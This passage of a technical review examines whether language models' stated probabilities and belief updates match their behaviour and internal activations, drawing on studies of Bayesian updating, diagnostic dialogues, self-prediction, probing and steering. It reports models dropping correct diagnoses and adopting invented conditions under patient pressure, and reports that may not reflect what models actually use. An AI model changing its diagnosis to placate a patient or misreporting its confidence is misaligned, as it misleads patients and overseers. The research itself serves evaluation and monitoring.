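| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models tended to be more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence coefficient and the log of the parameter count. But even the best models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

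All the slopes were below 1, which Imran and colleagues describe as under-updating, but a low slope can have other causes. Random errors in the likelihoods would flatten the line even if the model weighed evidence properly, and inconsistent updates flatten it too. In the poker study, if the figure of three to six times describes the spread of the updates, the correlation of 0.06 implies a slope of only 0.18 to 0.36, even though the updates were much too large. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the spread of the observed updates relative to the expected ones. This ratio is 0.65 for the Qwen model, so its updates were smaller than its own likelihoods implied.

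These models had not been trained to hold conversations, and Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a string of words may be a poor measure of the belief that guides action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies the coefficient to the verbal reports of three chat models playing games with hidden information. In one game, the opponent is one of two types, which play each move with known probabilities. If the first type plays move A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should raise the log-odds of the first type by ln 2, or 0.69. The correlation between reported and correct updates declined as the games went on. A short test could therefore overstate how reliable a model's reports would be late in a consultation.

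Two studies used the guessing game Twenty Questions, which resembles a diagnostic interview in form. Filbry and colleagues had models identify 40 animals, one at a time. At each turn, the model rated how well each animal on its current list fit the answers so far, and the software normalised the ratings. The reference posterior combined the model's own likelihoods for the separate answers. They collected probabilities both as written numbers and from tokens. Without reasoning, the models soon became inconsistent with their own likelihoods, and the weaker ones ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

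*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* uses a simpler measure, the log-probability of the true answer after each turn, computed from the model's token probabilities. Recent Qwen3 models struggled to update even when the researchers controlled for question quality, and further training taught models to update coherently. Computing this measure requires knowing the true answer but not the likelihoods. However, a model that jumps to the right animal on weak evidence scores better than one that raises its probability by the correct amount, and a misleading reply should lower the probability of the true answer. The measure is therefore informative only as an average over many games.

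*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a rule that turns a prior and some evidence into a new distribution. It calls the difference between that distribution and the Bayesian one the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the paper calculates this gap as the KL divergence from the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. In the three-disease case, a model that stated the prior and likelihoods in the table would have a gap of zero if it then gave updated probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. As in the poker study, the beliefs are described only as the model's own, so the result may not be about written reports alone.

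Chen and colleagues tried several methods of getting a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others led the model to use a rule of thumb it had apparently learned. Surprisingly, these rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian updating.

### Why a non-Bayesian update can predict better

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the best predictions only when its inputs are right. Suppose a model says that a finding occurs in 80% of patients with disease B and 20% of patients with disease A, when the true figures are 50% and 40%. If a patient must have one disease or the other and the odds of B start at 0.6, the true posterior probability of B is 43%. Exact updating from the model's own likelihoods gives 71%. A cautious rule of thumb that raises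 the odds only to 0.9 gives 47%, which is inconsistent with the model's likelihoods but much closer to the true probability.

Overlapping findings can cause a similar error. If three independent findings each favour B by four to one, together they favour it by 64 to one. But if the second and third mostly follow from the first, the true figure might be only six to one. Starting from even odds, the probability of B is 98% in the first case and 86% in the second. A model that reads the whole case at once may allow for the overlap, even if it states likelihoods for each finding without considering the others.

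A large gap between a report and the calculated posterior therefore doesn't prove that the report is unfaithful, because the likelihoods used in the calculation were also elicited from the model and may be less faithful than the report. If a model's stated likelihoods for a symptom strongly favour B, but its reported probability of B barely changes when the symptom is added, the likelihoods may misdescribe how the model diagnoses.

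Correcting a model's poor likelihoods is a better remedy than preferring incoherent reports. Developers could, for example, use published figures on how common a symptom is in each disease. Forcing the model's reports to agree with the uncorrected likelihoods could make both its predictions and the log worse.

### When the current belief predicts the next one

He and colleagues applied the martingale test to changes in belief while a model reasons. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, questions about future events, debatable opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. These scores are neither the models' own stated probabilities nor token probabilities.

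When a model reasoned by itself, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction had a positive Martingale Score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. A score of 0.037 means that a belief starting at 0.8 moves up by about 0.02 more per step than one starting at 0.2, although such differences can add up over many steps. He and colleagues call this tendency to update in favour of existing beliefs "belief entrenchment".

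Some of the results don't fit this interpretation. All three negative scores came from paper review when the model was told to stick to its initial view, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative, but none significantly.

A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can also get a positive score if it starts out underconfident. Suppose it gives a 0.6 probability of illness to patients who are actually ill 80% of the time. After it sees the result of the test described earlier, its belief will rise to 0.67 on average. If it also gives 0.4 to patients who are ill 20% of the time, its Martingale Score will be 0.70. A model that hedges in its first sentence and becomes more confident as it works through the problem would produce the same pattern. Random error in the judge's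 scoring of the first belief lowers the Martingale Score, because a belief scored too high will tend to fall at the next step.

He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero produced worse forecasts, as measured by the Brier score. The test is therefore useful where nobody knows the right answer, but this relationship doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. They found no such relationship for paper review, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. Their experiments did not include a search for outside evidence, so they provide little evidence about how a model reacts to a new test result.

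*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale idea to repeated answers. The researchers had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with earlier answers in the context, and calculated the exact probability of each option from the tokens. These probabilities drifted at first and then settled. The models received no new evidence, so the early drift came from their own previous answers. If written reports behave similarly, the first few entries in a diagnostic log could change for the same reason.

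### Diagnostic conversations

BayesBench includes a medical task with 100 cases, 25 at each of four levels of urgency (emergency, urgent, observation and routine). A simulated patient describes five to eight groups of symptoms, one per turn, and may report them accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on a self-diagnosis. The model has to judge both how urgent the case is and how far to trust the patient's description. The task has no exact reference posterior, so Samanta and colleagues compared the model's token probabilities with the correct labels.

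By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style. But the average error in their urgency judgments stayed roughly flat as symptoms accumulated. Even when the patient reported accurately, models moved "urgent" cases up to "emergency" 54–95% of the time. Larger models also tended to move "observation" cases down to "routine".

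With accurate patients, five of the seven models gave the correct level a final probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower when they had replied to the patient than when they had only read the symptoms. The difference was within the range of chance only for the two largest models. A model's replies can therefore affect its later probabilities even when the medical facts are the same.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested how models respond when a patient adds pressure but no evidence. Nine models each read 1,391 cases, ranked their five leading diagnoses, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. A simulated patient then argued for a diagnosis over three turns without mentioning any new symptom, and the model gave a new list after each turn. The patient's diagnosis could be correct, close to correct, an unrelated disease, a problem with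 an unrelated organ, or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome".

A patient's opinion may carry a little information, since patients know things about themselves that they haven't said. Repeating the opinion adds no information, and a patient can't have a disease that was invented. Yet the models switched to the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. Most changes came after the patient's first objection.

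| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a close alternative | Adopted an invented condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with further medical training, which seems to have helped. Checking only whether a model agreed with the patient would miss many of the changes in its diagnoses. In the table, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never accepted an invented disease, but it still changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of those conversations.

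In two control conditions, the patient named no disease. The Jensen–Shannon distance between Claude Sonnet 5's first and last lists was 0.16 when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question, which is roughly how much a list changes without pressure, and 0.67 when the patient expressed mild doubt. The models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, so these distances probably depend more on which diseases entered or left the list than on changes in confidence.

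High confidence did not reliably stop models from abandoning a diagnosis. Of the diagnoses it had rated 5 for confidence, MedGemma abandoned 1.9% after neutral questions and 26.7% after the patient expressed doubt. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 93.5% of its own 5-rated diagnoses after doubt. Manoranjan and colleagues found similar results for six of the open models when they measured confidence from token probabilities instead. They had switched reasoning off in all nine models, so reasoning models might keep their diagnoses more often or might find arguments for the patient's view.

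This study shows that a list of stated diagnoses can change a great deal without clinical evidence. It can't show whether the model changed its mind or only what it told the patient. A developer could investigate this by forking the conversation after the last objection and asking the model which test to order next. If the model ordered a test for its original diagnosis, it probably changed the list to placate the patient. If it ordered one for the patient's diagnosis, the list accurately reported a bad update.

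*MedClarify* does part of the updating in software instead of in the model. Llama 3.3 70B lists candidate diagnoses with confidence scores, and a Bayesian update then adjusts the scores by combining old and new evidence. The system generates several questions and asks the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Its measure of uncertainty accounts for how similar the diseases are, based on their places in the international disease classification, so doubt between two types of pneumonia counts for less than doubt between pneumonia and a heart attack.

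Such a system must avoid counting evidence twice. In the three-disease case, the odds of B against A should go from 0.6 to 2.4. If the model's new scores already take the whole case into account, they will imply odds of 2.4. Software that multiplied these by the old odds would get 1.44, because it would count the initial preference for A twice. The update requires a likelihood for the new reply alone, which is harder to obtain than another list of diagnoses.

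On 469 cases with most of the clinical details hidden at the start, *MedClarify* named the correct disease first 26.9 percentage points more often than the model did in a single answer. Most of this gain came from asking questions at all, since the gain was 5.7 points over a system that also asked questions but chose them without the information measure. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of Bayesian updating from the effect of choosing better questions.

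For a developer who wants a log, the main attraction of this design is that the software uses the recorded distribution to choose the next question. The distribution is a faithful record of the system, though not necessarily of the language model inside it, whose original scores may follow some other rule. Filbry and colleagues suggest that modern reasoning models may no longer need software to control their updates so strictly, since models that did their own updating performed about as well in their tests. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities so that people can inspect it and the model stays consistent between conversations.

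### What agreement with Bayes' rule leaves open

A model can calculate a posterior correctly and then not use it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move in their matrix games given what each model had said about its opponent, and found that the models generally earned less than that move would have earned. The models may have believed their reports and still chosen badly, but either way the reports would have been a poor guide to how they played.

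Coherence also depends on whether related questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on each that returns $1 if the event happens, for $0.60 and $0.50. The model pays $1.10 and gets back at most $1. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, usually more than half of the sets of answers allowed such bets. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

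The models could evidently follow the rules of probability when they could see their earlier answers. Log entries that stay in the context may therefore look more coherent than reports from separate forks only because the model has adjusted each number to fit the one before it.

Incoherent reports can also be faithful, as in the earlier case of a model whose decisions overreact to every test result. To tell whether a report is faithful, researchers have to measure behaviour separately from the report. Filbry and colleagues let the model choose its own experiments, but they scored each run by the probability the model reported for the true protein. A model that calculated the posterior perfectly could still score fairly well even if it chose experiments carelessly and never used its reports to decide what to do next.

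## Reports compared with the model's own answer probabilities

The answer distribution gives the probability that a model would name each candidate, rather than the probability it ought to assign to each under Bayes' rule. A developer can measure this distribution without knowing any likelihoods or costs, so it is a convenient standard for checking a report. But different ways of measuring it can give different results, and some researchers deny that a report should match it.

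### Scoring names and counting samples

One method, which Feng and colleagues used, records the probability the model gives each name on a fixed list of diagnoses at the point where the diagnosis belongs. When a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of those tokens' probabilities. Llama models, for example, split "depression" into "de" and "pression". If the model gives "de" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "pression" 0.9, the probability of "depression" is 0.36.

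Long names tend to score lower because their scores are products of more numbers below 1. A common correction takes the nth root of the product for a name of n tokens, which gives "depression" a score of 0.6, but the result is no longer the probability that the model will write the name. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.1 and the other three have probabilities near 1, the model will write the name about 10% of the time, but its corrected score is 0.56. The uncorrected product is therefore the better guide to what the model would answer.

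The other method is to ask the question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count them. This works even when the developer can't see token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before each answer. Its weakness is sampling error. With 50 samples, an answer with a 1% probability has about a 60% chance of never appearing.

The two methods can disagree when a disease has more than one name. Suppose a model would complete a diagnosis with these probabilities:

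| What the model writes | Disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" | Heart attack | 0.30 |
| "myocardial infarction" | Heart attack | 0.25 |
| "pulmonary embolism" | Pulmonary embolism | 0.35 |
| "lung clot" | Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 |
| Anything else | Other | 0.05 |

A developer who scores only "heart attack" and "pulmonary embolism", then rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, gets 0.46 and 0.54. One who samples answers and groups them by disease gets about 0.55 and 0.40, which makes heart attack the leading diagnosis instead of pulmonary embolism. Adding up the probabilities of all the names for each disease would fix the first method. But Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that some strings have no obvious place in such a sum. For example, it isn't clear how much "probably a heart attack" should count towards heart attack.

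A change in wording can also look like a change in belief. If a laboratory report uses the term "myocardial infarction", the model may start using it too. "Heart attack" might then fall from 0.30 to 0.10 while "myocardial infarction" rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The disease's total probability is still 0.55, but a developer who tracks only "heart attack" would see its odds relative to pulmonary embolism fall to a third.

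### Stating a probability and completing a sentence

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, tested ten open models on about 1,300 scenarios with known probabilities, involving dice, coins, arbitrary choices and rates of illness. They presented each scenario both as a multiple-choice question about a probability and as a text that stopped just before the outcome. For the unfinished text, they recorded the token probabilities of the possible outcomes and rescaled them to sum to 1.

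In one scenario, Sam works in a hospital, but the text doesn't say on which ward. Surgical wards employ 18% of healthcare workers. The text gives the rates of three conditions among surgical staff and among other staff. Sam's probability of having each condition is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group.

| Condition | Surgical staff | Other staff | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
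| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, it assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, "11%". When it had to complete a sentence about which condition Sam was most likely to have, it assigned 99.08% to anxiety, although burnout is more likely. It then calculated the figures for burnout and anxiety correctly, but still concluded that anxiety had the highest rate.

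This is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it first appears. The multiple-choice question covers one condition, while completing the sentence requires comparing three, and the model had to do that before it could write out any calculation. A closer comparison would be to have the model state all three probabilities and then check whether its completion favours the highest one.

The same pattern appeared in other scenarios. Most models could state the correct probability for a coin, but their completions often favoured the wrong outcome if the text mentioned an earlier flip. With dice, Mondal and colleagues gave partial clues, such as that the result was greater than 3. Every model completed the text correctly when the clues left only one possible result. When several results were possible, the models often favoured one that was not the most likely, even though they could usually use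 the same clues to answer a direct question correctly.

Completions also depended on features unrelated to probability. When the text described options A and B as equally likely, the models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. In the illness scenarios, Mistral Small put on average 25% of its probability outside the list of conditions, because it often assigned probability to asterisks that would make the diagnosis bold. Rescaling hides this, so logs of both token probabilities and stated probabilities should record the total before rescaling.

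### Asking a model to summarise its own answers

Asking a model which answers it might give tests its self-knowledge more directly than asking it about dice and patients, as Mondal and colleagues did. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called SelfReflect for this purpose. An ideal summary of the model's possible answers might say that the answer is most likely Paris but could be Marseille, if those are the answers the model gives when asked repeatedly.

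The measure applies the idea of sufficiency to text. If a summary contains everything that a sample of the model's answers reveals, the sample should be no better than the summary for predicting another answer. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question, then 50 more in which they hide one word at a time. A second model guesses each hidden word, once after reading the first 50 answers and once after reading the summary. The score is the average distance between the second model's probabilities in the two cases, so lower is better.

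They tested 16 ordinary models and four reasoning models on 1,000 factual questions from each of three datasets. Their baseline was the greedy answer, which is produced by choosing the most probable token at each step and usually mentions only one possibility. The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | 20 samples, then summary |
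|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | 96 | 105 | Reasons by default | 90 |

Asking these models for a summary produced a worse description of their answers than the greedy answer alone. Showing them 20 of their own answers before asking produced a better one. The greedy answer is a strong baseline because a model often gives the same answer every time, as Gemma 3 27B did for 71% of the questions.

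Kirchhof and colleagues found that in 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summary after reasoning offered several possibilities although its sampled answers all agreed. The greedy answer erred in the opposite way, naming only one possibility in the 46% of questions where the samples contained several. When told to consider alternatives, the model apparently listed plausible answers, whether or not it would have given them.

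Such a list can be useful even if it doesn't match the model's own answer probabilities. On one set of questions, a second model judged that the summaries written after reasoning included the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for greedy answers. Similarly, a list of possible diagnoses might include the right disease even if the model would never have given it as the final diagnosis.

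SelfReflect is better at detecting missing answers than wrong probabilities. It scored a summary that said which answer was most likely higher than one that only joined the same answers with "or" in 74% of cases, where chance is 50%. The results therefore show that the models struggled to list the answers they might give, but are weaker evidence of how accurately the models would have assigned probabilities to those answers.

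A developer could avoid the problem by sampling diagnoses from several forks and counting them. That would give a better record of the answer distribution than asking the model for it directly, but it would not draw on the model's self-knowledge.

### Stated confidence and token probability across 30 models

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and what caused an event. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers compared with the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled over the available options.

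Averaged over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt, the two kinds of confidence had a correlation of 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored higher on both kinds than base models, which have only learned to continue text. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and −0.005 within the tuned models.

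For individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged only 0.135, so each accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. This is the figure that matters for a log, because a developer needs to know whether a model's stated confidence is lower on the cases where its token probability is lower, and these models' reports were a poor guide to that.

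Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to saturation. If a model's token probabilities are 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on three questions and it writes 10 each time, its reports can't correlate with the probabilities because they don't vary, even though each is a reasonable rounding.

More varied reports correlated better with token probabilities but tended to be further from them in value, so a good correlation doesn't mean that the numbers agree. It doesn't mean that they are accurate either. On a task about humorous changes to the names of films and artists, reported confidence and token probabilities were closely related even though the models were often wrong. Both may have reflected how familiar a name looked.

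The researchers also told three models to make their stated confidence reflect the probabilities in their final layer. The correlation went from 0.27 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance, so the new wording didn't give these models access to their token probabilities. Asking for a confidence barely changed the token probabilities, so this effect is unlikely to explain the weak match.

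Most of the 30 models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Smolin and Wilder found that reports from weak models also predicted decisions poorly. The correlation rose with size among the base models but stayed flat or fell among the tuned models. The study doesn't establish how well the strongest current models would do.

### Whether token probabilities are the right standard

Wagner and Abend argue that nobody should expect a model's reported distribution to match its own answer probabilities. They distinguish three distributions that are easy to confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

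- The **completion distribution** describes how people continue a text. After "The coin landed on", it depends on how often writers choose "heads", which may have little to do with this coin.
- The **response distribution** describes which answer a model should give to a question. A model asked to predict the next flip does best by saying "heads" every time, so the ideal token probability is 1.
- The **event distribution** describes the world. Here the probability of heads is 0.6, and a model can express it by writing "60%".

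The first distribution mixes beliefs with habits of expression. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers already assume it, and earlier research found that language models were biased towards calling bananas green. The second distribution mixes beliefs with the aim of giving the best answer. The later stages of training reward individual responses, and a model would maximise that reward by putting all its probability on the best one, but developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

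By this argument, if a model believes that disease B has a probability of 0.57, it should still name B every time it is asked for the most likely disease. Its answer distribution would then give B a probability of 1, while its report would give 0.57. The report is honest and the answer is the best available, despite the gap of 43 percentage points. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat such gaps as a calibration failure.

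They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but argue that a model aiming for accuracy has no reason to misstate a probability that the user asked for. Developers can therefore improve these reports with ordinary training, whereas training a model to give the best answer works against making its token probabilities match the world.

This is a good argument against reading a token probability of 0.95 as a belief of 95%, but it doesn't make token probabilities uninformative. If models were perfect at giving the best answer, their token probabilities would always be close to 1 and could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran found that in four models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Real models seem to fall between the ideals that Wagner and Abend describe.

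The argument also can't justify every mismatch. The most likely outcome should get the highest token probability whether a model is estimating probabilities or choosing the best answer, and in Llama's completion about Sam it doesn't. The argument can justify the models' preference for option A, because when two options are equally likely, choosing A every time is as good a prediction as any other.

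### What a mismatch shows

A mismatch in level is therefore weak evidence that a report is unfaithful. It is more worrying if the report and the answer distribution rank different options first. If a model reports that disease B is most likely but usually answers A when asked for the most likely disease, the report is a bad guide to its answers. Before concluding that the model misreports its belief, a developer should check whether B's probability is split between several names for B, whether the order of the options matters, and whether the model had the same chance to reason before giving the report as before giving the answer.

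Comparing updates requires a similar allowance. Suppose a model states the correct probabilities in the three-disease case, but its training has sharpened its answer probabilities, making every log-odds four times as large.

| | A, B, C before | A, B, C after | Change in log-odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Answer distribution | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 5.55 |

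Both rows contain the same information, although the answer distribution appears to overreact. Over many findings, the two sets of updates would have a perfect correlation and a slope of 4. A developer could estimate this slope from some cases and check whether it holds in others. If the slope varied from one finding to the next, the report would be leaving out something that affects the model's answers, or including something that doesn't affect them.

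None of the comparisons in this section tested whether stated distributions track how the models update. Mondal and colleagues varied the evidence but compared completions with the true probabilities. The other two studies used questions with fixed facts, so they tested only whether reports match the model's answer distribution at one moment.

Even a close match between a model's reports and its answer probabilities would have limits. Feng and colleagues' medical cases showed that the answer probabilities indicate which disease a model would name if it had to answer now, but not whether it will answer or keep waiting.

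### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Even when a report matches a model's behaviour, the model may have predicted that behaviour from general knowledge of how such systems behave, as anyone else could. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model then predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

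| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

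Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Averaging several other models' predictions gives them an advantage because some of their random errors cancel out. It is fairer to take each model's predictions separately and compare how well they fit its own behaviour and that of other models. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Self-reports from frontier models were not detectably better either, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

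For harmful behaviours, the models' predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. For tests of ability, they gave themselves higher scores.

It is unclear how far this applies to answer probabilities, because Blandfort and Pawar measured dispositions, which are rates of behaviour over many situations. They suggest that a single computation could contain the information needed to predict one response, but that a rate over many situations exists only in the model's general way of responding. A diagnostic report concerns one case already in the context, so the model could have access to its probabilities for that case even if it has little information about its general habits. Researchers can use probes to test whether the activations contain information about those probabilities.

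The result applies more directly to general claims, such as a model's statement that it usually orders two tests before giving a diagnosis. A developer should check such a statement against the record of past consultations. The model has no clear advantage in reading that record either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured behaviour in other situations, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour, while those of a separate model given the same history correlated at 0.28. Similarly, Kirchhof and colleagues found that people who read samples of Qwen2.5 72B's answers summarised them about as well as the model did (90 and 88 on the measure used earlier).

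Their method of comparison is also useful for stated probabilities. Any competent model tends to have both higher stated confidence and higher token probability on easy questions, so even the weak correlation that Zhang and colleagues found could come partly from which questions models generally find easy. To rule this out, researchers could choose cases on which two models have different answer distributions, and check whether each model's report is closer to its own distribution than to the other's. If it were no closer, the reports might still be reasonable estimates of the probabilities, but they would do little to help a developer find out why one particular model had reached an unusual diagnosis.

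## Reports compared with beliefs read from the model's activations

Stated probabilities and sampled answers both come from questioning the model, and the model may form a view only in order to answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to an experiment in which a model played a guessing game about a secret concept. The experimenters concluded that the model's belief was changing because its later answers about the secret drifted. But the model may never have settled on a secret, in which case each answer showed only what it favoured when asked. The same objection applies to a log of stated probabilities.

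The original run computes the model's activations before anyone asks for a report, so a probe on those activations can estimate what the model was already inclined to answer.

### Training and checking a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for that token. Call one such list x. For each candidate k, a simple probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, then turns the scores into probabilities:

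score(k) = w(k) · x + b(k)

P(k) = e^score(k) ÷ (sum of e^score over all candidates)

Researchers collect activations from many cases, label each one, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. They then test the probe on new cases, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels by coincidence.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. For DeepSeek-R1, a probe that used one token's activations at a time was right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. An attention probe, which uses learned weights to combine the activations of all the tokens so far, was right 88% of the time on average over the whole course of the reasoning. The same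 kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%.

The random-label check mainly rules out a flaw in the test that would give any probe a high score, because a probe that has learned random labels will score near chance however much it can compute. Boppana and colleagues take the result as a sign that the attention probe reads an answer already in the model and doesn't work one out itself, which is more than the result supports.

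The labels determine what a probe estimates. Suppose a model gives disease B a probability of 0.57, names B whenever someone asks for the most likely disease, and is right in 57% of such cases. Four probes trained on the same activations could then give different results:

| What the labels record | What an ideal probe would output for B |
|---|---|
| Which disease the patient has | 0.57, or another number if the activations contain evidence the model ignored |
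| Which disease the model finally names | 1 |
| The probability the model states | The number the model is about to write |
| Whether the model's diagnosis is correct | 0.57, with no separate figures for A and C |

Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct are especially easy to misread. A model might be right more often about skin diseases than about heart diseases. Its activations identify the subject of the case, so a probe can learn to give skin cases a higher score. But the model may never use the subject to judge how likely it is to be right. The probe would then estimate the model's accuracy well without measuring any belief the model has about its own accuracy.

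Such cues can be strong in forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model news articles and questions about future events. It was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected signs of a likely answer in the articles would predict correctness well, whether or not the model's own confidence depended on those signs.

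### Steering as a causal test

A probe finds a correlation. To test whether the model uses what the probe found, researchers change the activations and see what happens. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + α × v

A common choice for v is the model's average activations when it is confident minus its average activations when it is unsure. If v affects confidence, a positive α should raise confidence and a negative α should lower it.

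Miao and Ungar (2026) did this for three small open models in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They asked each question with 11 prompts that drew out different levels of confidence, and compared activations within each question so that its difficulty couldn't explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on a set of general-knowledge questions was 48.5%. It fell to 18.9% with α at −0.75 and rose to 88.3% with α at 0.75. A direction calculated from math problems also worked on other subjects, though its effect on Qwen2.5 7B was small.

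The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but it may not represent the model's confidence that it is right. A direction that only made the model write larger numbers would pass the same test.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict accuracy from activations at the end of a prompt that didn't mention confidence. They measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right. In a Qwen model, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. They then compared the probe's weights with those of a probe for stated confidence. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions, was below 0.04 at every layer.

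Miao and Ungar infer that the model keeps "how likely am I to be correct" separate from "how confident do I say I am". But two directions at right angles can carry related information. Suppose two activation values have a correlation of 0.8 across cases, and one probe reads only the first while another reads only the second. The probes' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, yet their outputs also have a correlation of 0.8. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones, but the same objection applies to that result.

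Their other method, which calculated directions from differences between averages, separated confidence from accuracy less clearly. The cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, the prompt they print asks for the confidence first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change therefore came from the instruction to solve the problem, not from the solution. The effect on actual reports is also uncertain, because Meyer and colleagues, who tested newer models, found better calibration when the confidence came in the same response as the answer.

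Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the reports. For each math problem, the probe supplied a target confidence, and the software picked the steering strength that produced that confidence on average. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
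| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although its figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The method nearly guarantees the improvement, because the researchers trained the probe on the model's measured accuracy and then steered the model until it wrote the probe's estimate. A developer could get the same calibration by logging the probe's output and ignoring the model's report. The steered number would also predict the model's next actions poorly, unless the model's decisions changed along with it.

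### What confidence does to a decision

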